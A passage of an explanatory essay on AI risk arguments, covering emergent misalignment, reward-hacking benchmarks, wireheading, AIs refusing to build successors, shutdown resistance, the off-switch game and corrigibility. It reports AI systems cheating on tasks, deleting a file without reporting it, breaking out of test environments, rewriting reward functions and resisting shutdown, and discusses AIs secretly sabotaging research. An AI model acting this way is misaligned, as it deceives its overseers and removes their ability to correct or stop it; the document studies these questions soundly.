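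Also in their experiments, the models usually learned to write insecure code well before they became misaligned, so stopping the training early prevented the misalignment while preserving an average of 93% of what they had learned. Stopping early helps only if developers know which behaviour to check for. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. A single score would hide those differences.

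These experiments give Railton's idea some support by suggesting that a model's moral dispositions are connected, so that training it to deceive users about code also affects its answers about violence. But Railton's idea depends on a connection between morality and general ability. If that connection were strong, a model whose moral dispositions worsened should also become much worse at solving problems. Domingues and colleagues warn that earlier tests could confuse misalignment with a loss of ability, and their benchmark measures the two separately. For now, emergent misalignment is good evidence that a capable model's good behaviour can depend on a fairly small amount of training.

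### Do more capable models cheat less?

Tests of cheating allow a more direct comparison between models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to measure. Researchers gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted the runs in which the models cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

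The table combines rates from Gray Swan's own page with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
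| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the world's most capable models are at the top of this table, which fits the idea that more intelligent systems behave better. But the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the differences may be due to how those companies train their models. Anthropic's two models cheated at the same rate, even though Fable 5.2 is clearly more capable. Capability could also reduce cheating without improving a model's values, because a model that can easily do a task honestly has less reason to take a shortcut, just as students who know the material have less reason to copy.

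Results from a harder set of tasks were less encouraging. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises with strict limits on what they may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less. AISI thinks the details of a model's training strongly influence how much it cheats. One exercise was impossible to solve because of a mistake in the set-up. The model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert.

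Some models in AISI's tests explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway, much like Dung's amoralist professor. When AISI later asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules.

A model's cheating rate also depends heavily on its circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. So a model that cheats in 0.8% of Gray Swan's scenarios may cheat at a different rate elsewhere.

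None of these tests measures kindness, and an agent that takes shortcuts on a programming task doesn't necessarily wish anyone harm. They are still relevant, because a mind that reliably did the right thing wouldn't cheat its users, and very capable systems sometimes do. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. To find out whether intelligence itself improves behaviour, researchers would have to compare models that differ in ability but had the same moral training, in situations where cheating would help them succeed.

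### Whether a moral machine would keep humans around

Even if a superintelligence reliably acted morally, humanity would be safe only if morality favoured keeping humanity alive. Müller and Cannon mention in passing, without advocating the view, that there are some arguments, such as evolutionary ones, that human extinction would be ethically best. A superintelligent being might come to agree, perhaps without harming anyone.

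The philosopher Derek Shiller defended a conclusion of this kind in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argued that people have a strong moral reason to make the future much better if they can do so with fairly little sacrifice. People may one day be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives. In that case, Shiller concluded, humanity should bring about its own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to those beings.

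One objection to this is that the artificial beings might have no experiences, in which case their lives wouldn't be good for anyone. Another is that better lives for someone else wouldn't make up for the end of humanity, just as most parents wouldn't swap their children for happier ones. But people who expect a machine to discover the moral truth can't assume that it favors humans, because if moral realism is correct, morality doesn't depend on what humans want. Dung remarks that if extinction really were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it, which is surely not what most people mean when they say that a wise machine would be kind.

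A kind machine might also let people live but make their important decisions for them. Even a well-meaning machine could be wrong about some moral questions, as well-meaning people have often been. If people had permanently given up those decisions, nobody could correct its mistakes.

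## Would a superintelligent machine disable or destroy itself?

A machine with terrible goals would be harmless if it never pursued them. Some people expect it to find a way to feel good and then do nothing, or to decide that its task is pointless and switch itself off. Others think it would refuse to make itself smarter, or would slowly degrade by learning from its own output. The scholarly case for each of these four predictions is different.

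### Hacking the reward

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and gave the rats a bar that switched on the current. The rats pressed it compulsively instead of looking for food. AI researchers call the equivalent in machines *wireheading*, where an agent tampers with its own reward signal instead of achieving what the signal is meant to track.

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach used this idea against Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* reports that Bach joked in a tweet that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". Turning the planet into paperclips is very hard, so the AI would give itself the reward directly and then idle, like the hero of *The Big Lebowski*. Stanisław Lem had a similar idea in his 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*,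 where smart machines look for the easiest way out of a task and some play stupid so that people will leave them in peace.

Bach's "theorem" has no proof, but Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), had already analysed the idea more carefully. They gave idealized agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. An agent that receives its reward as part of what it observes can set that reward to 1, the maximum, for as long as it likes. Suppose it would otherwise earn an average of r per step. It will start using the box, at the latest, when it thinks the probability that the box exists is more than

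1/(2 − r).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent has to be about 67% sure.

An agent whose goal is to observe a particular result also uses the box, because it can show itself that result. So does an agent that tries to predict its observations, since it can use the box to make them very predictable. Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau considered, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box, because it can't learn anything about the world from observations it wrote itself.

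### Paperclips and the paperclip count

Whether a superintelligence would hack its own reward function, as Bach predicts, depends on what it values. Suppose it can either make 1,000 real paperclips or change its counter to read one billion. If it values a high count, it will change the counter. If it values paperclips, it will make the 1,000, even though changing the counter is easier, because changing the counter produces no paperclips. Similarly, parents of a sick child look for a doctor, even though it would be easier to imagine that the child is well.

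*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a 2016 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about agents that can rewrite their own goals. Rewriting is harmless, in the sense that the agent won't abandon its original goal, when the agent judges possible futures by the goal it has now. If it judges each future by whatever goal it would have by then, it has a reason to adopt a goal that is easy to satisfy. An agent that keeps its original goal could still be dangerous if that goal was, for example, to turn everything into paperclips.

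Bach's argument therefore applies best to agents that value a reward signal. Hibbard (2013) similarly argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the rats are a precise analogy for an agent that learns from rewards, but that other kinds of agent have no reward signal to tamper with.

### What a wireheaded machine still has to lose

Even an agent that values only its reward might not become idle. Ring and Orseau also considered what happens if something in the environment can change the agent's code. Once the agent has set its reward to the maximum, it can lose reward only if something alters or deletes the code. In the simple case they analysed, the best strategy for such an agent is the same as for one whose sole aim is to survive. They point out that, unlike a human drug user, the agent keeps its ability to reason and to receive information about the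 world.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent may well end up valuing the reward signal, because it cannot learn from any observation whether people were rewarding a good result or the sending of the reward itself. Cohen and Hutter give an example in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is, and an agent reads the number through a camera. To find out whether its reward depends on the box or the camera, the agent holds a piece of paper with another number in front of the lens. The reward matches the number on the paper, so from then on the agent tries to make sure that the camera sees a 1 forever. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids or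 from people who might interfere.

A simple calculation shows how much protection can be worth. Suppose a wireheaded agent gets one unit of reward at the end of each year that it survives, for up to 100 years. If its chance of surviving any given year is s, its expected total is

s + s² + … + s¹⁰⁰ = s(1 − s¹⁰⁰)/(1 − s).

| How far ahead the agent cares | Expected total at 99% annual survival | Expected total at 99.9% |
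| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 4.85 | 4.99 |
| 100 years | 63 | 95 |
| For ever | 99 | 999 |

Over a century, the small improvement in annual survival adds about 32 years of reward. If the main threat to the agent is people who want to repair it, it has a strong reason to disempower them and no better use for its resources.

The incentive is much weaker for an agent that cares only about the next few years. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar distinction for AI systems that try to score well in training. A system that cares about its reward over a whole task might eventually try to take over, while one that cares only about the reward for its current action might be less likely to. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sighted agents as a possible solution but have concerns about them. Their conclusion depends on the agent planning far ahead and being able to overpower people,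 so it doesn't imply that every wireheaded system would be dangerous.

### Whether trained systems care about their reward

A system trained with rewards doesn't necessarily value them, just as people evolved to have children but often care more about food or sex. However, some experiments suggest that language models can learn to pursue the reward signal itself.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had two small models grade their own answers and used the grades as rewards. If honest grades average at most r, a model that always gives itself full marks raises its average reward by at least 1 − r. When summarizing news articles, one model's grades for itself rose to about 0.95, while the real quality of its summaries was about 0.05. A copy trained with an outside grader reached a quality of about 0.20. A third copy graded itself but got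 its reward from the outside grader, and it was also overconfident, but much less so.

These models were too small to have worked out a clever plan. Training strengthened whatever earned a reward, and giving high grades was easier to learn than writing good summaries. The other model inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right.

A more drastic kind of tampering is rare so far. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened in less than 1% of cases, and under conditions that may never arise in normal training. However, further training against such behaviour didn't eliminate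 it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its developers or the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They made two copies of a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The first copy learned from made-up documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and the second learned that it rewarded honesty. Both were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. The first copy broke the promise 87% of the time, and the second did so 9% of the time. For a version from earlier in the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%.

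Following a grader isn't wireheading, since the model doesn't tamper with the reward signal. But these results suggest that more training can make a model pursue its score more strongly, and Bach's joke requires an agent of that kind. They don't suggest that such a model would stop working once it had a good score.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that if an AI system mostly wants to help but also has a desire to score well that makes its work sloppy, developers could satisfy that desire. The proposal is mainly for systems that can't yet overpower their developers.

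Even if most superintelligent systems would hack their reward and then do nothing, a company that had spent billions of dollars on one would change the training and try again. Developers would keep going until they found a design that didn't fail this way, so the objection works only if every capable system does. The scholarly literature on wireheading partly supports the objection. It contains good arguments that some agents would tamper with their reward, but it also gives reasons to think that these agents could still be dangerous.

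### Refusing to build a successor

The legal scholar Peter Salib accepts the standard argument for AI risk and argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a more capable successor could threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons that a superintelligence could threaten people.

Giving the successor the same goal may not help. Suppose an AI values only the paperclips it makes itself. A successor with a copy of that goal will value only its own paperclips, so the two will compete for steel, and the successor will probably win.

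The AI could instead train its successor on the same measure of success, but trained systems often come to value something slightly different from what the training rewarded. An AI rewarded for making paperclips might have come to value bending metal into paperclip shapes. Its successor might discover that casting them is faster, and come to value casting. The successor would do better on the original measure, but it would be a disaster by the values of an AI that cares about bending.

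An AI that could improve itself would refrain from doing so only if it understood this danger and didn't yet know how to align a successor with its own goals. Salib therefore asks in what order AI systems are likely to acquire these three abilities.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing the risk, self-improvement, alignment | Waits until it has solved alignment | Low |
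| Seeing the risk, alignment, self-improvement | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Self-improvement, seeing the risk, alignment | Improves for a while, then stops to work on alignment | Moderate |
| Self-improvement, alignment, seeing the risk | Improves itself as far as it can | High |
| Alignment, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as far as it can | High |

Salib thinks the order in the top row is by far the most likely because easier abilities tend to come first. Most people can understand the argument for AI risk, only a few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. If alignment were easy enough for AI to solve first, people could probably solve it soon too. Salib predicts progress will plateau for a time at roughly the human level, "at least if the AIs have any say".

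AI systems would also have to act together, since one that held back might lose out to one that didn't. Salib suggests that they could coordinate better than people do, perhaps by showing one another their code. They might stop people from building a superintelligence by corrupting data or adding bugs to researchers' programs. That could save humanity, but by secretly sabotaging research, AI systems would already have taken an important decision away from people.

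The argument is also weaker for an AI that has little to lose. Suppose an AI can achieve a fraction V of what it wants by staying as it is, while an aligned successor would achieve all of it and a misaligned successor would achieve none. Building the successor is then worthwhile if the chance that it turns out aligned is greater than V. An AI that already runs most of the world's factories might have a V of 0.8 and sensibly wait. An AI that developers are about to retire might have a V of only 0.02, so a 3% chance of alignment would be enough to justify building the successor.

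Salib wrote in 2024 that GPT-4 could explain these risks but didn't seem very good at AI research. AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, and progress has not levelled off. This doesn't refute Salib's prediction, which concerns systems that pursue their own goals and have some choice about whether to do the research. Today's models mostly do it because people tell them to. But the reluctance Salib describes can't protect anyone while AI systems are carrying out people's decisions.

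Anthropic's blackmail tests suggest that a motive like the one Salib describes may be plausible, although Salib's argument doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4 also resisted a successor that shared its values. The argument only partly matches the lay objection. Salib says that AI could still hack, deceive people or control weapons without improving itself, and that people could create a superintelligence without AI's help.

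### Seeing that the goal is senseless

The cognitive scientist Richard Loosemore comes closest to arguing that a dangerous AI would disarm itself. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) discusses an imaginary superintelligence that tries to maximize human happiness by forcing everyone onto a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in pleasure. The machine carries on even when people protest that this isn't what they meant.

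Loosemore thinks this story contradicts itself. A superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, that its estimates can be wrong and that it sometimes has to stop thinking before it has considered everything. If its plan conflicted with everything people told it about happiness, the obvious explanation would be that its reasoning had gone wrong. To continue anyway, it would have to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they weren't. Loosemore concludes that even the worst-designed system of this kind would notice the problem and make itself safe by redesigning itself to weigh many considerations at once, as human brains do.

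In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online debate about the paper, critics reply that Loosemore has confused beliefs with goals. The machine could listen to the protests, update its beliefs and understand that its programmers had made a mistake. But if its goal is to produce a certain brain chemistry, their opinion gives it no reason to stop. Dung's amoralist professor is in a similar position.

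Loosemore replies in the debate that an AI that behaved so foolishly throughout its development would never learn enough to outsmart humanity. That would be a good reply if the nanny misunderstood the world, but it knows how to make the drip and how people will react, and it could plan as well as a machine with a sensible goal. Loosemore is right that an AI with the goal of doing what its programmers *mean* would take their protests seriously. But its safety would then come from that goal, which they might fail to give it.

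Current systems test Loosemore's argument better than those of 2014 did, because they are not the rigid logical machines it criticizes. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* observes that language models have to learn early in training what people mean by words like "honesty" and "helpfulness". That makes them less likely to take an instruction absurdly literally, but it doesn't guarantee that they will act on what they understand. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, the late version of o3 sometimes acknowledged in its reasoning that its developers wanted honesty, then broke its promise anyway and did nothing to repair itself.

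Loosemore's paper is a fully developed scholarly version of the claim that a badly designed AI would make itself harmless, but its main premise looks false. Loosemore doesn't claim that the machine would lose the will to exist, and no scholar seems to have developed a serious argument that superintelligence leads to despair. Many people believe life has no ultimate meaning and still go to work, and a machine might similarly conclude that nothing matters objectively and still pursue the goal its training gave it.

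There is a more technical argument that some machines would prefer to die. In 2016 Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter studied an idealized agent that treats death as a reward of zero from then on. If its rewards are always negative, death is its best possible outcome. For example, an agent that expects −0.3 a year for 100 years can avoid a total of −30 by dying at once. Adding 1 to every reward changes its expected total to +70, so it tries to stay alive. The preference for death has nothing to do with wisdom or despair, and developers could easily change the rewards if their system kept switching itself off. The argument is at most a partial counterpart to the public objection, because only certain reward schemes have this effect.

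### Decay from training on its own output

The prediction that AI will degrade by training on its own output became popular in 2024, when Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published a study of *model collapse* in the journal *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next version on text the first had written, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval building, the ninth version produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Unusual material tends to disappear first, because if one version happens not to write about something, the next version can't learn about it.

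The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that the result depends on whether the original data is replaced. Shumailov and colleagues had mostly replaced the old data with each version's output. When Gerstgrasser's team added the new output to the old data instead, the errors stopped building up.

A simple case shows why. Suppose each version only has to estimate people's average height from a sample, and each sample adds a random error with variance v. If every version learns only from a sample that the last one generated, the errors accumulate, and after n versions the variance is nv. If each version adds its sample to all the earlier ones, the nth sample is only 1/n of the total, so its error moves the estimate by only 1/n as much. The variance is then

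v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds about 1.65v. After 100 versions, it is 100v if each sample replaces the last and about 1.63v if people keep everything.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, and found the same pattern in models that generate text, images and molecules. Later results were more mixed. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues kept all the data but trained each version on a sample of fixed size, because computing power is limited. These models deteriorated more than models trained on all the data, but they didn't collapse. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a small share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

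Bad data can therefore slow progress, but it is unlikely to make advanced AI destroy itself. A trained model is a file, and it doesn't decay with use. If a new version is worse, developers can go back to the old one. They can also remove mistakes from AI-generated material before training on it, which is especially easy in mathematics and programming, where software can check many of the answers. Language models have improved enormously since 2024, even though the web now contains far more text written by AI. Model collapse is a weak, partial counterpart to the objection because developers can avoid the training method involved.

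### Building a machine that wants to be shut down

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose designing AI systems to have being shut down as their only final goal, rather than expecting systems to end themselves. People would control the off switch and use it when a system had finished its task, so the system would do useful work in order to be switched off.

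If developers succeeded in giving an AI system the goal of shutting itself down, this would remove one of the main reasons to expect it to resist human control, because self-preservation directly conflicts with that goal. The goal could also act as a tripwire. If the system became capable enough to escape its restrictions and reach its own off switch, it would turn itself off, and its developers would learn how capable it was before it did much harm.

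A system whose goal is to be shut down might achieve it more easily by misbehaving than by doing its work. Goldstein and Robinson discuss whether such a system would manipulate people into switching it off, and argue that their proposal can overcome this difficulty. If developers shut the system down at the first sign of trouble, it has no need to do anything worse, but it may also be of little use to them.

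The proposal also requires developers to get the goal exactly right. A system whose only goal is to shut down has no reason to care what happens afterwards. If training instead gave it the goal of *staying* off, anyone who could restart it would be a threat, much as a person with a piece of paper is a threat to the wireheaded agent's camera, so it might try to get rid of those people before switching itself off.

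## Could people switch a dangerous system off?

Almost nobody is building machines that seek their own shutdown, so people would have to stop a dangerous system themselves. Many expect this to be easy. One argument is that people program the machines, so a machine won't do anything its makers didn't intend. Another is that people can unplug a machine, so unintended behavior wouldn't matter much.

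### Doing only what it is programmed to do

This claim goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him, usually because he hadn't worked out all the consequences of his own instructions. Chess programmers have the same experience when they lose to their own programs, despite knowing every line of the code. Turing also discussed machines that learn, and expected their teachers to know very little about what was going on inside the machines.

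Programmers write the code that trains the neural networks behind current AI systems, but they don't write the rules that the trained networks follow. A network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which start out random. The training program gives the network an example, measures the error in its output, changes each weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody chooses the final weights or writes a line of code that specifies whether the system will blackmail an executive. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, describes the process as automated trial and error on a huge scale, and adds that even the engineers in charge have little idea what goes on inside the resulting systems.

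A trained network still follows its program, because every step is arithmetic that someone told a computer to do. But this doesn't mean anyone foresaw or wanted the result. King Midas, for example, got exactly what he asked for and regretted it. Lovelace was writing about originality rather than safety, so her remark is at most a partial match for the objection.

### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Turing imagined keeping intelligent machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the talk.

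Some systems are easy to switch off. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, which doesn't know that anyone could shut it down and couldn't prevent it. The difficulty starts with systems that know about their off switch and can interfere with it, because staying on is useful for most goals.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a reason even such a system might leave its off switch alone. In their off-switch game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

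Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

on average, while switching itself off is worth 0. A perfectly informed human would allow the action if it was good and stop it if it was bad, so deferring to that human is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by deferring to the human, because the human's decision to press the switch is evidence that the robot's action would have been a mistake by its own standards. A power loss caused by lightning would not be evidence of this.

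Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this result in general. If the human always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human errs one time in five, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2,

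which is still the best option. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, all it sees in the human is a one in five chance of losing something good.

| The robot's belief | The human | Act immediately | Switch off | Defer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | Never errs | −2 | 0 | **6** |
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | Errs one time in five | −2 | 0 | **3.2** |
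| Certain of +10 | Errs one time in five | **10** | 0 | 8 |

The robot defers to this fallible human only if it estimates that the action has between a one-in-three and an eight-in-nine chance of being good. If the chance is lower, the robot switches itself off, and if it is higher, the robot goes ahead without asking.

A robot is sometimes right to ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to give an off switch to a toddler it was taking to preschool. They also warn developers not to make a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because a robot that has no idea can't do anything useful for them. Extra uncertainty reduces a robot's usefulness more when the robot has more actions to choose from, so the loss may be greatest for the most capable systems.

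### Reasons not to defer

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows that even a small chance of human error can make it better for an AI to act without asking. In the paper's example, Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure she would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is perfectly reliable, because Rob then avoids bad bookings. But if the chance that her answer misrepresents her preferences is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better by not asking. Alice might mumble, lie or deceive herself, and it is hard to be 99% sure that someone isn't doing any of these.

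Neth agrees that Rob is behaving sensibly, given what it believes, but points out that the result now depends on Rob's initial beliefs about Alice. The off-switch game was attractive because developers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly. Specifying the machine's initial beliefs about those preferences instead may be just as hard. A machine that was wrongly confident might carry out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turned the sky orange.

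Neth also questions whether a machine would always want to learn what people prefer. The proof assumes that the machine maximizes expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because the information could mislead it. Correct updating also takes too much computation to guarantee in general, and a machine that knows it might update badly can have a good reason to refuse even free information.

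A human who reasons perfectly may not be enough either, if the machine knows something the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which an assistant has some code for deleting files, and only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system. Code for the new system would crash an old computer. A user with an old computer who can't tell which code the assistant has should therefore say no, even though the code may be fine. An assistant that knows its code is for the old system can do better by running it without asking.

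Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a further limitation that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could get that information elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out and then decide for itself. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) concludes that, without extremely precise design, the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

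The off-switch game is still the best formal support for optimism about shutdown. It shows that intelligence doesn't inevitably lead a system to resist shutdown, and it suggests how developers might prevent such resistance. But it only partly supports the lay objection, because it assumes the robot's goal is already to do what is best for people.

### Corrigibility

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term *corrigibility* for an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. According to Thorstad's summary of their definition in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. A system that obeyed its shutdown button but built a successor without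 one would not meet this definition.

Thornley concentrates on a narrower *shutdown problem*, which is to design an agent that

1. shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button,
2. doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

It is easy to meet only some of these conditions. An agent that does nothing never resists shutdown, but it isn't useful. Thornley proves three theorems that help explain why meeting them all is hard. Under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent that distinguishes well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences. And the more an agent cares about the future, the more it will give up now to influence whether the button is pressed later.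 An agent patient enough to run a long project might therefore use some of its resources to protect itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria across a broad class of situations.

Thorstad gives the best recent defence of the lay view. He argues that to show AI is an existential risk, one must show that agents would resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe and people have asked them to stop, not just that they sometimes resist. He compares this with a dog that wants to eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when told to because it also has preferences about what to do after a command. He adds that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that something has gone badly wrong, so an agent that cares at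 all about people should take it seriously. Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that *always* do what people want. Thorstad replies that a dog may often disobey and still not eat its owner, and that Thornley's point is very far from showing that agents would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

This is a good argument that a slightly misaligned system might still accept shutdown, but a weaker defence of the off switch as a separate layer of safety. The four-part calculation by Cappelen and colleagues uses the chance that oversight fails *given that alignment has already failed*. A system that obeys because it cares about people is safe mainly because alignment has partly succeeded. People would need the switch most with a system that didn't care about them, and a request to stop would give that system no reason to obey. Thorstad's argument is therefore only a partial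 counterpart to the public objection, because it shows only that nobody has yet established that shutdown would be hard in the cases that matter.

In tests, some leading models have resisted shutdown, though clearer instructions usually reduce this. Monitoring in tests also hasn't reliably caught every attempt to evade control.

Solutions may also reduce an agent's performance. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained simple agents not to prefer longer lives to shorter ones. The agents collected coins on a small grid, where they could press a button to make the game last longer. After training, they chose short and long games about equally often and collected nearly as many coins as possible in each. Such an agent has little reason to resist shutdown. But an ordinary agent would extend the game and collect more coins, and Thorstad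 notes that the difference can be arbitrarily large. Companies may not accept that loss of performance unless convinced that shutdown resistance is a serious danger.

### The Checkpoints argument

Even if a machine did resist, people might have many earlier chances to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this idea as the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
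2. These include people building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. So people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

Public critics have given several reasons to doubt that people would lose control of a dangerous AI. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply it with energy and chips until the whole economy was automated. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI destroying humanity and turn the computers off. By 2023 Schmidt himself was calling AI an existential risk, mainly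 because of misuse.

| Checkpoint | What people could do | Why Swoboda and colleagues have doubts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building it | Decide not to | They may not recognize the danger or agree to stop |
| Resources and automation | Withhold power, chips or labour | It could make money on financial markets and manipulate people |
| Weapons | Keep it away from them | It could hack its way in |
| Shutdown | Turn it off | It could make backups or threaten damage if anyone tried |

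Swoboda and colleagues think the most promising checkpoint is the one before anyone builds a superintelligence, but they aren't confident in it. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risks. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called in an open letter for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, but no leading company took part.

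Their case against the later checkpoints is less decisive because it assumes a system that already far exceeds people at hacking, persuasion and planning. A system only somewhat better than people, or better at only some of these things, might well fail to break into a weapons facility. People could still catch it at that stage if they were looking and willing to act on what they found.

The Checkpoints argument fully matches the lay objection, since its conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe. Its weakness is that people may not use the opportunities they have, just as most smokers could have stopped at any of several thousand cigarettes but didn't. Some checkpoints may also be hard to notice, because an economy becomes automated one job at a time and nobody has to approve the whole change.

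### Why people might not pull the plug

Shutting down a system becomes more harmful as people come to depend on it. Cappelen and colleagues warn of points of no return once AI is deeply integrated into the economy, and Swoboda and colleagues mention power grids, financial networks and communications. Suppose officials suspect that a system will cause a disaster that kills a million people. If switching it off would cause 5,000 deaths, they should do so once they think the disaster is more than 0.5% likely (5,000 ÷ 1,000,000). If hospitals, food deliveries and electricity depend on the system, and switching it off would cause 200,000 deaths, the threshold rises to 20%. Officials might then wait for better evidence, even if the switch worked and the system did not resist shutdown.

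There may also be no single machine to switch off. A company can run many copies of a trained model in data centres in several countries. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights and can't recall the copies afterwards. If 1,000 organizations had a dangerous model and each was 99.9% likely to obey an order to delete it, the chance that all of them would obey would be about 37% (0.999^1000).

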